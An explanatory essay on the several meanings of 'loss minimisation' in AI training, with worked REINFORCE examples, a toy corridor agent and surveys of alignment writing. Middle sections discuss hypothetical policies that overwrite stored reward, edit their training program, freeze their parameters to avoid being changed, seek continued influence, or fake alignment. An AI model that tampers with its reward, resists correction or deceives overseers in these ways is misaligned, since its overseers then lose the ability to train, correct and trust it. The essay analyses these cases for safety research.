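# What "loss minimisation" means when describing what a trained policy optimises

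## How a loss is computed and what it does in training

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how far a system's output is from a desired output. Engineers produce the behaviour of a modern AI system by training a neural network rather than by writing the behaviour out by hand. They run the network on examples, compute a loss for its outputs, and adjust the numbers inside the network so that the loss falls. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores given to its actions, the number usually has the opposite sign and is called a reward, and training adjusts the network so that the reward rises. People often summarise this by saying that a trained system "minimises its loss" or "maximises its reward". These phrases can refer to the arithmetic of training, to a mathematical function, or to an aim of the system itself. The arithmetic is the simplest of the three,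 and all sides of the debate accept it.

The word "loss" came from statistics. Campolo's *Loss* (2025) recounts that Abraham Wald used it in 1939 for the cost of an error, which he thought could often be expressed in money in questions of industrial production. Wald called the function a "weight function"; MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (L)* credits the name "loss function" to a 1949 paper by Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick. Wald's loss was a cost that somebody bore, but in machine learning, according to Campolo, the loss is a signal for updating a model's weights.

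### One training step

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each setting of the parameters gives a particular function from inputs to outputs, and this function is the policy. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, writes it as π(a | s, θ), the probability of action a in state s when the parameters have the values θ. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training distribution is the population of inputs that training examples come from, including how often each input occurs.

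In a step of language-model training, the program feeds the network the opening of a stretch of text, and the network returns one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The program then looks up which token came next in the text and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The loss is zero if the probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

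Next comes the gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while the others stayed put. The program moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For a quantity that training should raise, such as reward, the minus sign becomes a plus, and a University of Queensland textbook gives the rule in that form. Real training runs average the loss over a batch of examples and use refinements of the rule that adapt the step for each parameter. But a Manning book on building language models still describes the loop as standard deep learning with "a conventional cross entropy loss".

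### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and both logits are 0, so each token has probability 0.5. If the text continues with the first token, the loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.693.

For softmax combined with cross-entropy, the gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other (derived in Dai, 2024, *Softmax + Cross-Entropy Loss = Significant Gradient*). With two tokens whose logits are both 0, the correct token's logit has a gradient of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so raising it lowers the loss. If this logit is the only adjustable parameter, one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 raises it from 0 to 0.5. The probability of the correct token rises to about 0.622, and the loss falls to about 0.474. A second step would start from a gradient of about −0.378, so the updates shrink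 as the policy's predictions get closer to the data.

If the other logit is also updated, its gradient is +0.5, so the same step lowers it to −0.5. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* points out. That difference is now 1, so the probability rises to about 0.731 and the loss falls to about 0.313.

A real network computes each logit through a long calculation involving its parameters, and the program uses the chain rule to carry the −0.5 back to each parameter that influenced the logit. The same parameters also affect the outputs for other inputs, so a step taken on one example changes the policy's behaviour on many others.

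The update uses the slope of the loss, which here is the probability minus the label, rather than the loss value of 0.693. Engineers print that value mainly to monitor training. The step leaves the network with a logit of 0.5 instead of 0.

### Reward as a multiplier on the update

Reinforcement learning has no text to supply the correct token. The policy produces an output by sampling from its own probabilities, and a grader (a test suite, a human rater or another model) returns a score. The classic rule for learning from such scores is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced:

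change in θ = α (r − b) ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

The last factor is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the sampled action more probable. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, a reference level that can be 0 for now.

The rule reinforces whichever token the policy samples, in proportion to the reward. In the earlier example with two tokens at probability 0.5, suppose a grader gives reward 1 to the first token and 0 to the second. If the policy samples the first token, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, the logit rises by 0.5, the same update that cross-entropy produced. A reward of 2 would double this update. If the policy samples the second token, the reward of 0 makes the update zero. If a faulty grader gave the second token a reward of 1 instead, sampling it would lower the first token's logit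 by 0.5.

The formula comes from differentiating expected reward, which is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the rewards are treated as constants. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is the average of r ∇ ln π over actions sampled from the policy. A program can estimate that average by acting and recording scores, without any formula for how the grader works. The reward can therefore come from a source that can't be differentiated, such as a human giving a thumbs-up.

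Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that with a single learning rate for all parameters it equals that gradient times the rate. In the example, the logit rises by 0.5 half the time and stays the same otherwise, so its average change is 0.25. The derivative of expected reward with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is also 0.25. The theorem covers the direction of the average step, but does not guarantee that repeated steps lead to the policy with the highest possible reward. Williams also observes that expected reward is a definite function of the weights, but one that is unavailable to the learning system. The updates tend to increase expected reward without computing it.

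The two kinds of training differ greatly when the policy gives the right answer a low probability. At p = 0.01, cross-entropy raises the correct logit by 0.99 in one step, because the text supplies the answer. REINFORCE raises it by 0.99 only when the policy samples the right token, which happens one time in a hundred, so the average increase is about 0.01 per step. An action that the policy never tries earns no reward, so REINFORCE never strengthens it.

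Most tasks involve a sequence of actions, called an episode, with a score that may come only at the end. The simplest method multiplies the log-probability gradient of every action by the episode's total reward. If a language model writes a 500-token answer and a test suite scores it 1, all 500 tokens get the same multiplier, including those that made no difference. The tokens that helped stand out only when the gradients are averaged over many episodes. A refinement counts, for each action, only the rewards that came after it, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

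### Why the printed "loss" does not measure performance

Deep-learning software generally works by minimising a loss, so programmers who want a REINFORCE update write a function whose gradient is the right one and hand that to the software. Stanford University's *Policy Gradients* calls such a function a surrogate loss. In its simplest form it is

−(1/N) Σ ln π(a | s, θ) × weight

summed over N sampled actions, where the weight is the reward or some adjusted version of it. The software prints the value of this function under the name "loss", and a newcomer will naturally read it as a measure of how badly the policy is doing.

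The printed loss is not a reliable measure of how well a policy performs. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. The average printed loss is −p ln p, where p is the probability of the rewarded token. This is close to 0 both for a policy that almost always succeeds and for one that almost always fails. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.5, the policy succeeds five times as often, but the average printed loss rises from about 0.230 to about 0.347.

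Baselines make the point in another way. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update as it was. The probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so any change in the parameters that makes some actions likelier makes others less likely by the same total, and the average of ∇ ln π over the policy's own actions is exactly zero. A constant multiplied by zero contributes nothing. The printed number, however, does move. With p at 0.5 and a step size of 1, the results for three baselines are these:

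| Baseline | Change in correct logit if the policy samples the correct token | Change if it samples the wrong token | Average change | Average printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.347 |

The policy is the same in all three rows, and training pushes it in the same direction on average. Engineers use baselines because a good one makes the updates less noisy. In the middle row there is no noise, because both outcomes produce the same step. A common baseline is an estimate of the average reward the policy would get from the present state. The weight is then the action's advantage, the amount by which it did better or worse than that average. The effect of a reward of 0 also depends on the baseline. It produces no update when there is no baseline, but makes the action just taken less likely when the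 baseline is 0.5.

OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of a beginners' tutorial on reinforcement learning, describes a further difference from an ordinary loss. Cross-entropy on a body of text is computed on fixed data, so its values before and after a step are comparable. The surrogate loss is computed on actions sampled from the current policy, and that sample no longer represents the policy once the parameters change. The surrogate is therefore linked to performance only at the parameters that generated the data, for the first step. An engineer who kept minimising it on one batch could drive it towards minus infinity, by making the actions with negative weights ever less probable, while the policy's actual results collapsed. The chapter says the loss function "means nothing" and advises watching the average return, meaning the average total reward per episode.

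### Training and deployment

The same tutorial includes a complete small training program in which one function chooses actions and another computes the surrogate loss. The first function takes an observation, runs the network and samples an action from the resulting probabilities. Of the two, the program calls only this one during an episode. The environment returns a reward after each action, and the program appends it to a list that the network does not receive as input. When enough episodes have accumulated, the program passes the list to the loss function, computes a gradient, changes the parameters once and starts collecting episodes again. Some designers feed past rewards to the network as part of its observation, but the algorithm does not need this.

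When a person uses an ordinary deployed language model, its parameters are fixed. The network computes logits, the software samples a token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. There is no correct next token to compare against, and no training loss is computed. Engineers routinely measure a fixed model's cross-entropy on text held out from training to check its quality, but this doesn't change the model, because only a gradient step changes the parameters. A company may also store conversations and train on them later, in which case the loss is computed during that later run and affects the model it produces.

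The exception is continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its parameters while in use. The steps described above then run alongside the system's ordinary work, and each update changes the policy that handles the next input.

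## What "the policy minimises its loss" can mean

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Four usages of "loss" in AI* that people use "loss" for at least four different things. Someone who says the loss function updated a network is talking about computations that ran on a machine. A theorist who calls the same loss a smooth function of the predicted probabilities is talking about a mathematical object. An engineer who wants a loss "aligned with" writing good novels hopes the function somehow expresses a goal. The claim that an agent wants to minimise its loss is about how the agent makes decisions.

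Turner would keep the physical and mathematical usages but drop the description of a loss as expressing a goal, which some people defend. He would instead have researchers say how they want a system to think and why they expect a particular loss to produce that thinking. He accepts "the agent wants to minimise its loss" as shorthand if the speaker makes clear which kind of minimising they mean.

"The policy minimises its loss" often means that training selected this policy, from all those the network could have implemented, because its loss was low. This is a claim about the policy's history.

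### An agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of nine cells, numbered from the left. It has four moves, each one cell left or right. If it reaches a coin, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, its return (the total reward for the episode) is 0. During training, the coin is always in cell 9.

The policy has a single parameter, the logit for moving right; the logit for moving left is fixed at 0. The policy takes no input, so the probability of moving right doesn't depend on the agent's cell or the coin's position. Training uses REINFORCE with no baseline and a step size of 1. The logit starts at 0, so the agent initially moves right half the time. It reaches the coin only if it moves right four times in a row, which happens in one episode out of 16. Every other episode has a return of 0 and leaves the logit unchanged. In the first successful episode,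 each of the four moves adds 0.5 to the logit, raising it from 0 to 2. The probability of moving right is then about 0.881, which raises the chance of reaching the coin from about 0.06 to about 0.60. After enough successes, the agent moves right almost every time and its return is almost 1.

An engineer now places the coin with equal probability in any of the eight cells other than the starting cell. The agent still moves right, so it picks up the coin in cells 6 to 9 and misses it in cells 1 to 4. Its average return is 0.5.

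### Physical loss and mathematical loss

A claim about physical loss or reward is a claim about code and memory. In the corridor, a line of the program compares the agent's cell with the coin's cell and writes 1 or 0 into a variable, which the REINFORCE update reads. Anyone can check such a claim by reading the program and logging the values. After training, the engineer can delete the line that computes the reward, and the agent will still move right. Anyone who then said that the finished agent "is maximising its reward" in the physical sense would be talking about a number that no program computes.

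Mathematical loss is a function together with a distribution of data. Turner's example is the cross-entropy function paired with the idealised version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Theorems such as Williams's result on the average REINFORCE update are about objects of this kind. One measures a policy's loss by evaluating the policy on the distribution, exactly if the problem is small and by sampling if it isn't. This doesn't require looking inside the network.

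A bug can make the physical reward differ from the mathematical one. Suppose the program fails to reset the reward variable between episodes. After the first success the variable stays at 1, so every later episode scores 1 whatever the agent does, and the log shows a perfect record from then on. A constant reward contributes nothing to the average update, so only noise changes the policy. When the variable stuck, the agent's probability of moving right was 0.881 and its true success rate was about 60 per cent. Its success rate drifts from there. The mathematical reward for an episode that misses the coin is still 0, but the updates use the physical reward, which is 1.

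Whether a policy "maximises" a mathematical reward also depends on the distribution of coin positions and the set of policies it is compared with, so a claim that omits either is incomplete. With the coin always in cell 9, the agent that moves right has the highest return any policy could have. With the coin placed at random, it averages 0.5, while a policy that could see the coin and walk to it would get 1. But 0.5 is still the best possible average for policies that can't see the coin, because four moves from the middle reach at most four of the other eight cells.

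### What selection leaves in the network

The corridor agent moves right because moving right earned reward. An engineer can test this by running the same program again with the coin in cell 1, which will produce an agent that always moves left. The evidence comes from the training run and the effects of changing it, not from the finished policy. If an engineer set the logit to 8 by hand, the agent would be indistinguishable from a trained one with the same logit, even though no reward had selected it.

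This agent was selected for reward, but it contains only one number, which doesn't vary with the coin's position or the value of the reward variable. It represents neither the coin nor the reward, and it cannot prefer one outcome to another.

When researchers discuss selection in larger networks, they usually apply the idea to parts of a policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within an AI system that influences its actions, and says that training selects a pattern when it gains influence because of the behaviour it causes. Its example is a circuit that makes a robot grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even though the circuit only has to detect trash, not reward. For researchers who focus on selection, the main question is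 whether a history of selection is nonetheless a good reason to expect low loss in new situations.

The corridor example has a counterpart in trained networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents generally ran past it and continued competently to the end.

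These networks saw the screen, so unlike the corridor agent they could have learned about the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would bump into it by accident, which corresponds to the 0.5 in the corridor. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, even when the coin had never been moved in training, which suggests that it slightly influenced their behaviour. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the corridor, the same mixture would give the agent that always moves right an average return of 0.99, against 1 for an agent that walks to the coin. A policy with one parameter and no input can't learn anything from that gap, but a network that can see the coin can learn from a comparable one.

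It is tempting to say that the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for when such talk is justified, which compares two explanations of an agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it goes through:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The sum on the left runs over possible objectives R. Each term combines the prior probability η(R) with the probability of the trajectory if the agent were pursuing R. The other sum runs over "devices", which are policies described only by what they do. If the agent explanation makes the observed trajectories more probable on average than the device explanation does, the policy counts as goal-directed. If it also earns little reward in the new conditions, it has misgeneralised its goal.

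We can apply this to the corridor, with the coin in cell 2 and an agent that moves right four times. Suppose there are three candidate objectives with equal priors (reach the right end, reach the left end, reach the coin), and an agent takes the shortest route to whatever it pursues. Only the first objective predicts four moves right, so p_agt is 1/3, or about 0.333. Three devices with equal priors (always right, always left, and a random choice at every move) give the trajectory probabilities of 1, 0 and 1/16, so p_dev is about 0.354. The device explanation scores slightly higher, but slightly different priors would reverse the result. In an empty corridor, "it is trying to reach the right end" predicts nothing that "it moves right" doesn't. CoinRun has obstacles that differ from level to level, which a fixed run of moves would not get past, so there an objective helps predict what the agent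 does. But the objective supported by that behaviour is "go right", which includes neither the coin nor the score.

### "Motivated by loss" is several claims

A policy motivated by loss chooses actions for their expected effect on loss, reward or something close to them. If a network literally worked this way, one would expect it to represent some such quantity, predict how the available actions would affect it, and choose based on that prediction. Altering the prediction from outside should then change the choice.

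How easy it is to look depends on the design. In some systems, the programmer writes the planner and the value function, which rates how good a situation is, as separate pieces of software. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* notes that one can at least locate each in the computer's memory, even if nobody can interpret the contents. With model-free methods such as REINFORCE, planning may or may not develop inside the network, and if it does, its goal may not match the reward function.

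*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a less demanding definition, in which a system has a motivation towards X if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. This is explicitly a model of inputs and outputs and makes no claim about mechanism. The evidence for such a motivation is therefore behavioural, and it has to come from situations in which X and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together.

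Both standards leave X undefined. Turner gives two candidates for what X could be when a policy "wants to minimise its loss". The policy might act to keep a low value in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. Or it might act to make its predictions match the labels, trading off errors as cross-entropy does. A further candidate is that it acts so that training keeps it.

These would be hard to tell apart in ordinary training, since good predictions serve all of them. They would lead to different actions if a language model could interfere with its own training run by overwriting the stored loss with 0, obtaining the next page of the training text in advance, or freezing its own parameters. A policy optimising for a low stored value would overwrite it, although its predictions would be no better. One optimising for matching the labels would obtain the page, and one optimising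 for being kept would freeze its parameters, whatever the resulting loss. Overwriting the stored loss might not protect the policy from being changed, since a cross-entropy update doesn't use that value, but a REINFORCE update does use the stored reward, so overwriting the reward would change what training does.

The same problem arises if a policy is motivated to raise the reward recorded in the log files, which is a copy of the reward that training uses. *The behavioral selection model* points out that editing the log files directly does not lead training to favour such a policy. If the policy's best available option is to do the task well, both the logged reward and the reward used in training rise, and training strengthens the policy just as it would strengthen one that cared about the task. A policy's success in training can therefore depend on what it is able to tamper with as well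 as on its motivation.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay of January 2026, makes finer divisions. A reward-on-the-episode seeker acts for the reward of the current training episode. A return-on-the-action seeker acts for the quantity that reinforces its present action, which is the sum of the later rewards with each one discounted for delay:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard in training language models, the two behave identically. They can behave differently when different actions in an episode are subject to different criteria, for instance because the training algorithm limits how far each action's probability can move. Another kind of policy, the influence-seeker, acts so that it continues to shape the system's behaviour, even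 if that means less reward now. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* adds a policy that seeks reward for a wider "self", such as every model running on the same weights.

Redwood Research describes an experiment, called an honest test, that could distinguish some of these. The developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. An idealised reward-on-the-episode seeker would do so even knowing that the developers would then decline to deploy it, while an influence-seeker would leave the reward alone so that it could still be deployed. The test depends on the model believing the offer, because a model that suspects a trap may behave well whatever its goals are.

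These divisions matter because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues, very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. They also exclude some specification gaming from the pursuit of reward. For example, Redwood Research does not count a coding model's habit of writing expected answers into its program to pass a faulty test. The model may have learned this trick the same way the robot learned to grab trash.

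### No single reward to care about

Leo Gao goes further in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022) and argues that "reward" does not name any one thing a policy in the real world could care about. In the textbook picture of reinforcement learning, the agent sits outside its environment and receives observations and rewards through a fixed channel. A real system runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents embedded and notes that they have no well-defined channels for input and output. The textbook's single "reward" arrow stands for a chain in which something happens, sensors detect it, a program scores it, a memory register holds the score, and the training algorithm reads the register.

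A policy can intervene anywhere along this chain, and Gao lists policies that do. One does what the designers had in mind, and the reward function gives it a high score. Another alters the reward function so that it returns higher values. A third changes the register that stores the output, and a fourth makes a particular transistor in the processor misfire. All four score highly, and each optimises some fact about the world, such as the size of the number in a certain register. Gao argues that there is no separate thing, the reward itself, that a policy could optimise instead. Even if all four are means of getting training to pick this policy as the next one, Gao holds that "have the next policy be this one" is itself a preference about the world, and one that bypasses reward altogether.

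Suppose cell 1 of the corridor contains a computer terminal from which the agent can edit the training program, and the agent has enough moves to get there and type. It can then get a return of 1 by walking to the coin, by rewriting the comparison so that every cell counts as the coin's cell, by writing 1 into the reward variable, or by making the hardware fail in a way that gives the same return. "It maximises reward" is true of all these policies, and equally true of the earlier agent, which always moves right and can't use a terminal. To find out which policy an agent has, one would need to move the coin, lock the terminal, or disconnect the variable from the training algorithm, and see what the agent does.

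Gao's argument supports the claim that "reward" leaves open which fact an embedded policy cares about, but not Gao's stronger conclusion that such a policy cannot care about "reward" at all. Saying that a person "cares about money" also leaves open whether they want banknotes, a bank balance or what either will buy, yet it predicts much of their behaviour when these goals favour the same actions. Redwood Research uses "reward-seeker" in this looser way, for policies that pursue the literal reward variable or something very close upstream of it, such as the score a reward model would give. Gao comes near to the same position in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, which reserves "wireheading" for direct tampering with the signal that enters the training algorithm and describes it as about as close as an embedded policy can get to maximising reward. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes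 this from changing the reward function, from feeding it false inputs (by interfering with a camera, say), and from specification gaming, which needs no tampering and can occur even in the textbook picture.

Readers of both pieces objected that some systems plan with an explicit model of the world. If a cleaning robot rates its plans by how much trash they would leave, then covering its camera is a bad plan, because the trash would still be there. Such a robot seems to care about something definite. The objection holds for a robot that rates plans this way, but nothing guarantees that training will produce one. Another reader replied that a learned value function can also give a high rating to states in which the robot has tampered with its own reward.

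Training may not find a policy even if that policy would score highly. Gao says this depends on the power of the training algorithm, how easy the tampering is, and which policies the algorithm tends to favour. A commenter stressed that an update can only reinforce what the policy has done, so if an agent never touches the terminal, REINFORCE won't teach it to edit the program.

### When the physical implementation matters

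Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in a comment on Turner's essay that the physical implementation of a loss matters most when the loss depends on the reward that results from carrying out an action, or when a system learns to predict actions from their measured consequences. If a system learns by imitation, or from feedback on the steps of its work instead of the results, he sees no special significance in the loss's physical implementation. In those cases, gradient descent will not select policies for interfering with the machinery that computes their loss.

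In the corridor with the terminal, a program running REINFORCE carries out the agent's actions and then reads the reward variable. If the agent has just written 1 into that variable, the update makes everything it did in that episode more likely, including the tampering. Suppose instead that the agent learns from recordings of a person who always walks right. At each step the program computes the cross-entropy from the probability that the network gives to the person's move, and it never carries out the network's own choice. Any probability the network gives to "edit the program" is probability it doesn't give to the person's move, so the update reduces it.

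Christiano cautioned that a policy could still act in the world to change how the learning process runs, whatever kind of loss its trainers use. He added that, in a sense, no physical process can select purely for loss, because a pattern of thought that grabbed resources by means unrelated to the loss would eventually prevail, whatever the training code specified. Both concerns are about a system that can act on its surroundings. Tampering brings no benefit while a program is only comparing predictions with recorded moves.

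| Meaning of "the policy minimises its loss" | Test | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Physical loss: the stored number is low | Read the code and log the values | Saying it of a deployed model for which no program computes a loss |
| Mathematical loss: the policy does well on a function and a distribution | Evaluate it on that distribution against a stated set of rivals | Calling a policy optimal without naming the distribution |
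| Selection by training: the policy is there because its loss was low | Change the loss or the data, train again and compare | Inferring that the policy aims at low loss |
| Motivated by the stored value | Let the policy alter the number without doing the task | Citing any gaming of a faulty test as proof |
| Motivated by matching the labels, or by the rewarded outcome | Separate the match or outcome from the recorded score | Treating accurate predictions as proof of a wish to be accurate |
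| Motivated by being the policy that training keeps | Offer high reward for behaviour that would get the policy replaced | Taking a refusal of the reward as proof of good intentions |

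## The view that training selects policies for low loss

Anyone who knows a system's training data and loss function can often predict its behaviour without looking inside it. A language model trained on web text will very probably continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", because a model that didn't would have a higher loss on many pages. Predictions like this are the main reason to describe a policy by what training selected it for.

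In his comment on Turner's essay, Christiano defended using loss to reason about how a policy will behave. He took Turner to be advising researchers not to expect low loss from a policy merely because training had selected it for low loss, and to reason instead about how each update shapes what the policy tries to do. Christiano thought this worth doing but wanted to see it produce better predictions about existing systems. Meanwhile, he saw two advantages in asking whether a bad behaviour would receive a high loss. First, gradient descent tends to correct such behaviour given enough time, so the remaining worries are that training gets stuck or that a failure does catastrophic damage before it is corrected. Second, low loss across a broad range of training environments is some reason to expect low loss in others.

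Both inferences depend on what the training covers. The coin was always in cell 9, so the corridor agent's habit of moving right never raised its loss, and training had nothing to correct.

In the same discussion, Christiano described how he would predict the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He would assume that the model had certain knowledge and reasoning abilities, then ask what the best next-token prediction on the training distribution would be for a predictor with that knowledge and those abilities. If the prompt is a badly spelled school essay, for example, the best prediction is more bad spelling, even from a model that can spell. Christiano said that the method generally works well and that thinking harder about the training distribution explains many of the model's apparent errors. He called the method a way of making a best guess, which depends on empirical facts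 about what language models can learn.

### "Optimised" and "optimising"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) provides the standard framework for relating this kind of selection to a policy's own aims. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and good results alone don't make it one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search; the person who designed it searched for a shape that would hold water.

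Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, describes this as the difference between "optimised" and "optimising". Engineers can optimise a system for an objective without the system pursuing any objective, as with the bottle cap. If the system does pursue one, it may differ from the one the engineers used. The corridor agent resembles the bottle cap because its single logit cannot carry out a search.

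Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to score policies the base objective. If training produces a network that runs its own search, the network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion used in that search is its mesa-objective. A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to optimise, judging by its behaviour. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring objectives from behaviour, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective in this sense, because an objective can score 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else, but that objective can't be used to predict anything new. A mesa-optimiser is more likely to have an informative behavioural objective, because its search systematically picks outputs that serve its mesa-objective.

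Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of formulas:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The first formula describes training, which picks the parameters θ whose policy π_θ does best by the base objective. The second describes the network, which uses its parameters to compute the policy that does best by its mesa-objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first formula, so it affects the choice of parameters only through the policy it leads to. If two networks have different mesa-objectives but act identically in training, they get the same score.

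The formulas are idealised. The first assumes that training finds the best parameters available. The second assumes that the network contains a search and that this search finds the best policy for its objective. The central point holds even if both searches are imperfect, because the score still depends on behaviour.

In one of the paper's examples, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else can turn it on. The base objective rewards the light. A policy that maximises button presses and a policy that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can, so they score equally. The training data contain evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press, but a policy can ignore that evidence without losing any reward. If someone cut the wire and both policies knew it, only the one that maximises presses would have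 a reason to keep pressing.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate several forms of mismatch with a cleaning robot that scores well in training. If the robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, it will scatter the dust again when it gets the chance. If it maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, it may empty a potted plant. Another robot wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, and it would stop if it learned more physics. A mesa-optimiser could also perform well in training as a means to some unrelated end, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

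### When training might produce a search

A network could do well at many tasks with fixed rules. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe, for instance, needs only a few. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more useful as environments become more varied, and offer a simple model to explain why.

They measure optimisation power in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The base optimiser has P bits to spend, and the environment has N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search whenever it runs costs f(x) bits. The rest of the budget goes into tuning the network's fixed responses, and the N situations have to share it. The best amount of search is then

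x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best value of x is 0.5, so almost all the work goes into tuning. With ten situations, the best value is 5. Each situation then gets 7.5 bits from tuning and 5 from search, for a total of 12.5, compared with 10 without search. With 20 or more situations, it is best to put all the work into building the search, which supplies 10 bits in every situation.

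Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, so tuning for one often helps in others, and nobody knows the shape of f for a neural network. The model still gives a reason why selection for low loss could sometimes produce an optimiser. It does not predict what the mesa-objective would be, since x measures only how much the network searches.

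### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology had already worked on a similar problem. Elliott Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* illustrates it with a toy containing balls of different sizes and colours. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom, so only the smallest balls fall all the way through. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size.

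Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are on average fitter than those that lack it, and selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. There was selection of both traits, but selection for only the pumping, because the noise didn't help animals survive or reproduce.

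The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that if the same organisms have two traits, there can't be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010) replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that selection-for is a causal relation, which experiments can investigate like any other. For example, an experimenter could stop a heart from pumping while it still thumped, or muffle the thump while it still pumped, and see which change mattered.

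In the corridor, every agent that reached the coin during training also reached cell 9, but only reaching the coin caused the reward. Training therefore selected for reaching the coin, even though the resulting agent just moves right. We can correctly identify what training selected for and still know very little about what is inside the policy.

A ball's colour has no effect on whether it falls through, but a mesa-objective such as pressing the button helps cause the behaviour that earns reward. On Sober's definition, training can therefore select for that objective. It would have selected just as strongly for a lamp-lighting objective if the network had contained one. Low loss is evidence that the network contains a mechanism that can produce the right outputs, but many different mechanisms can do this.

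To learn which mechanism a network has, one can intervene on it. Sober gives a biological counterpart, in which researchers disable one of two correlated genes, then the other, then both. For an AI system, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests defining a cognitive pattern by the change that would remove it, and measuring its influence by how far the action probabilities move:

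influence = Σ_a p_removed(a) ln [p_removed(a) / p_original(a)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the corridor agent after its first success, resetting the logit to 0 lowers the probability of moving right from 0.881 to 0.5, so the pattern's influence is about 0.434. The essay offers the measure only as an illustration, because removing a set of weights may not correspond to removing anything meaningful. The measure would also have to be applied in situations that distinguish the candidate mechanisms.

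### One network and no population

Sober's toy sorts many balls without changing any of them, whereas gradient descent changes a single list of parameters. Gradient descent doesn't compare finished networks and discard the worse ones. REINFORCE does compare different sampled actions, but they all come from the same network.

This difference affects what the history of training can explain. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) reports Sober's argument that natural selection can't explain why an individual organism has the traits it does rather than different ones. Gradient descent can explain why an individual network has the traits it does, because it alters the same network that incurred the loss.

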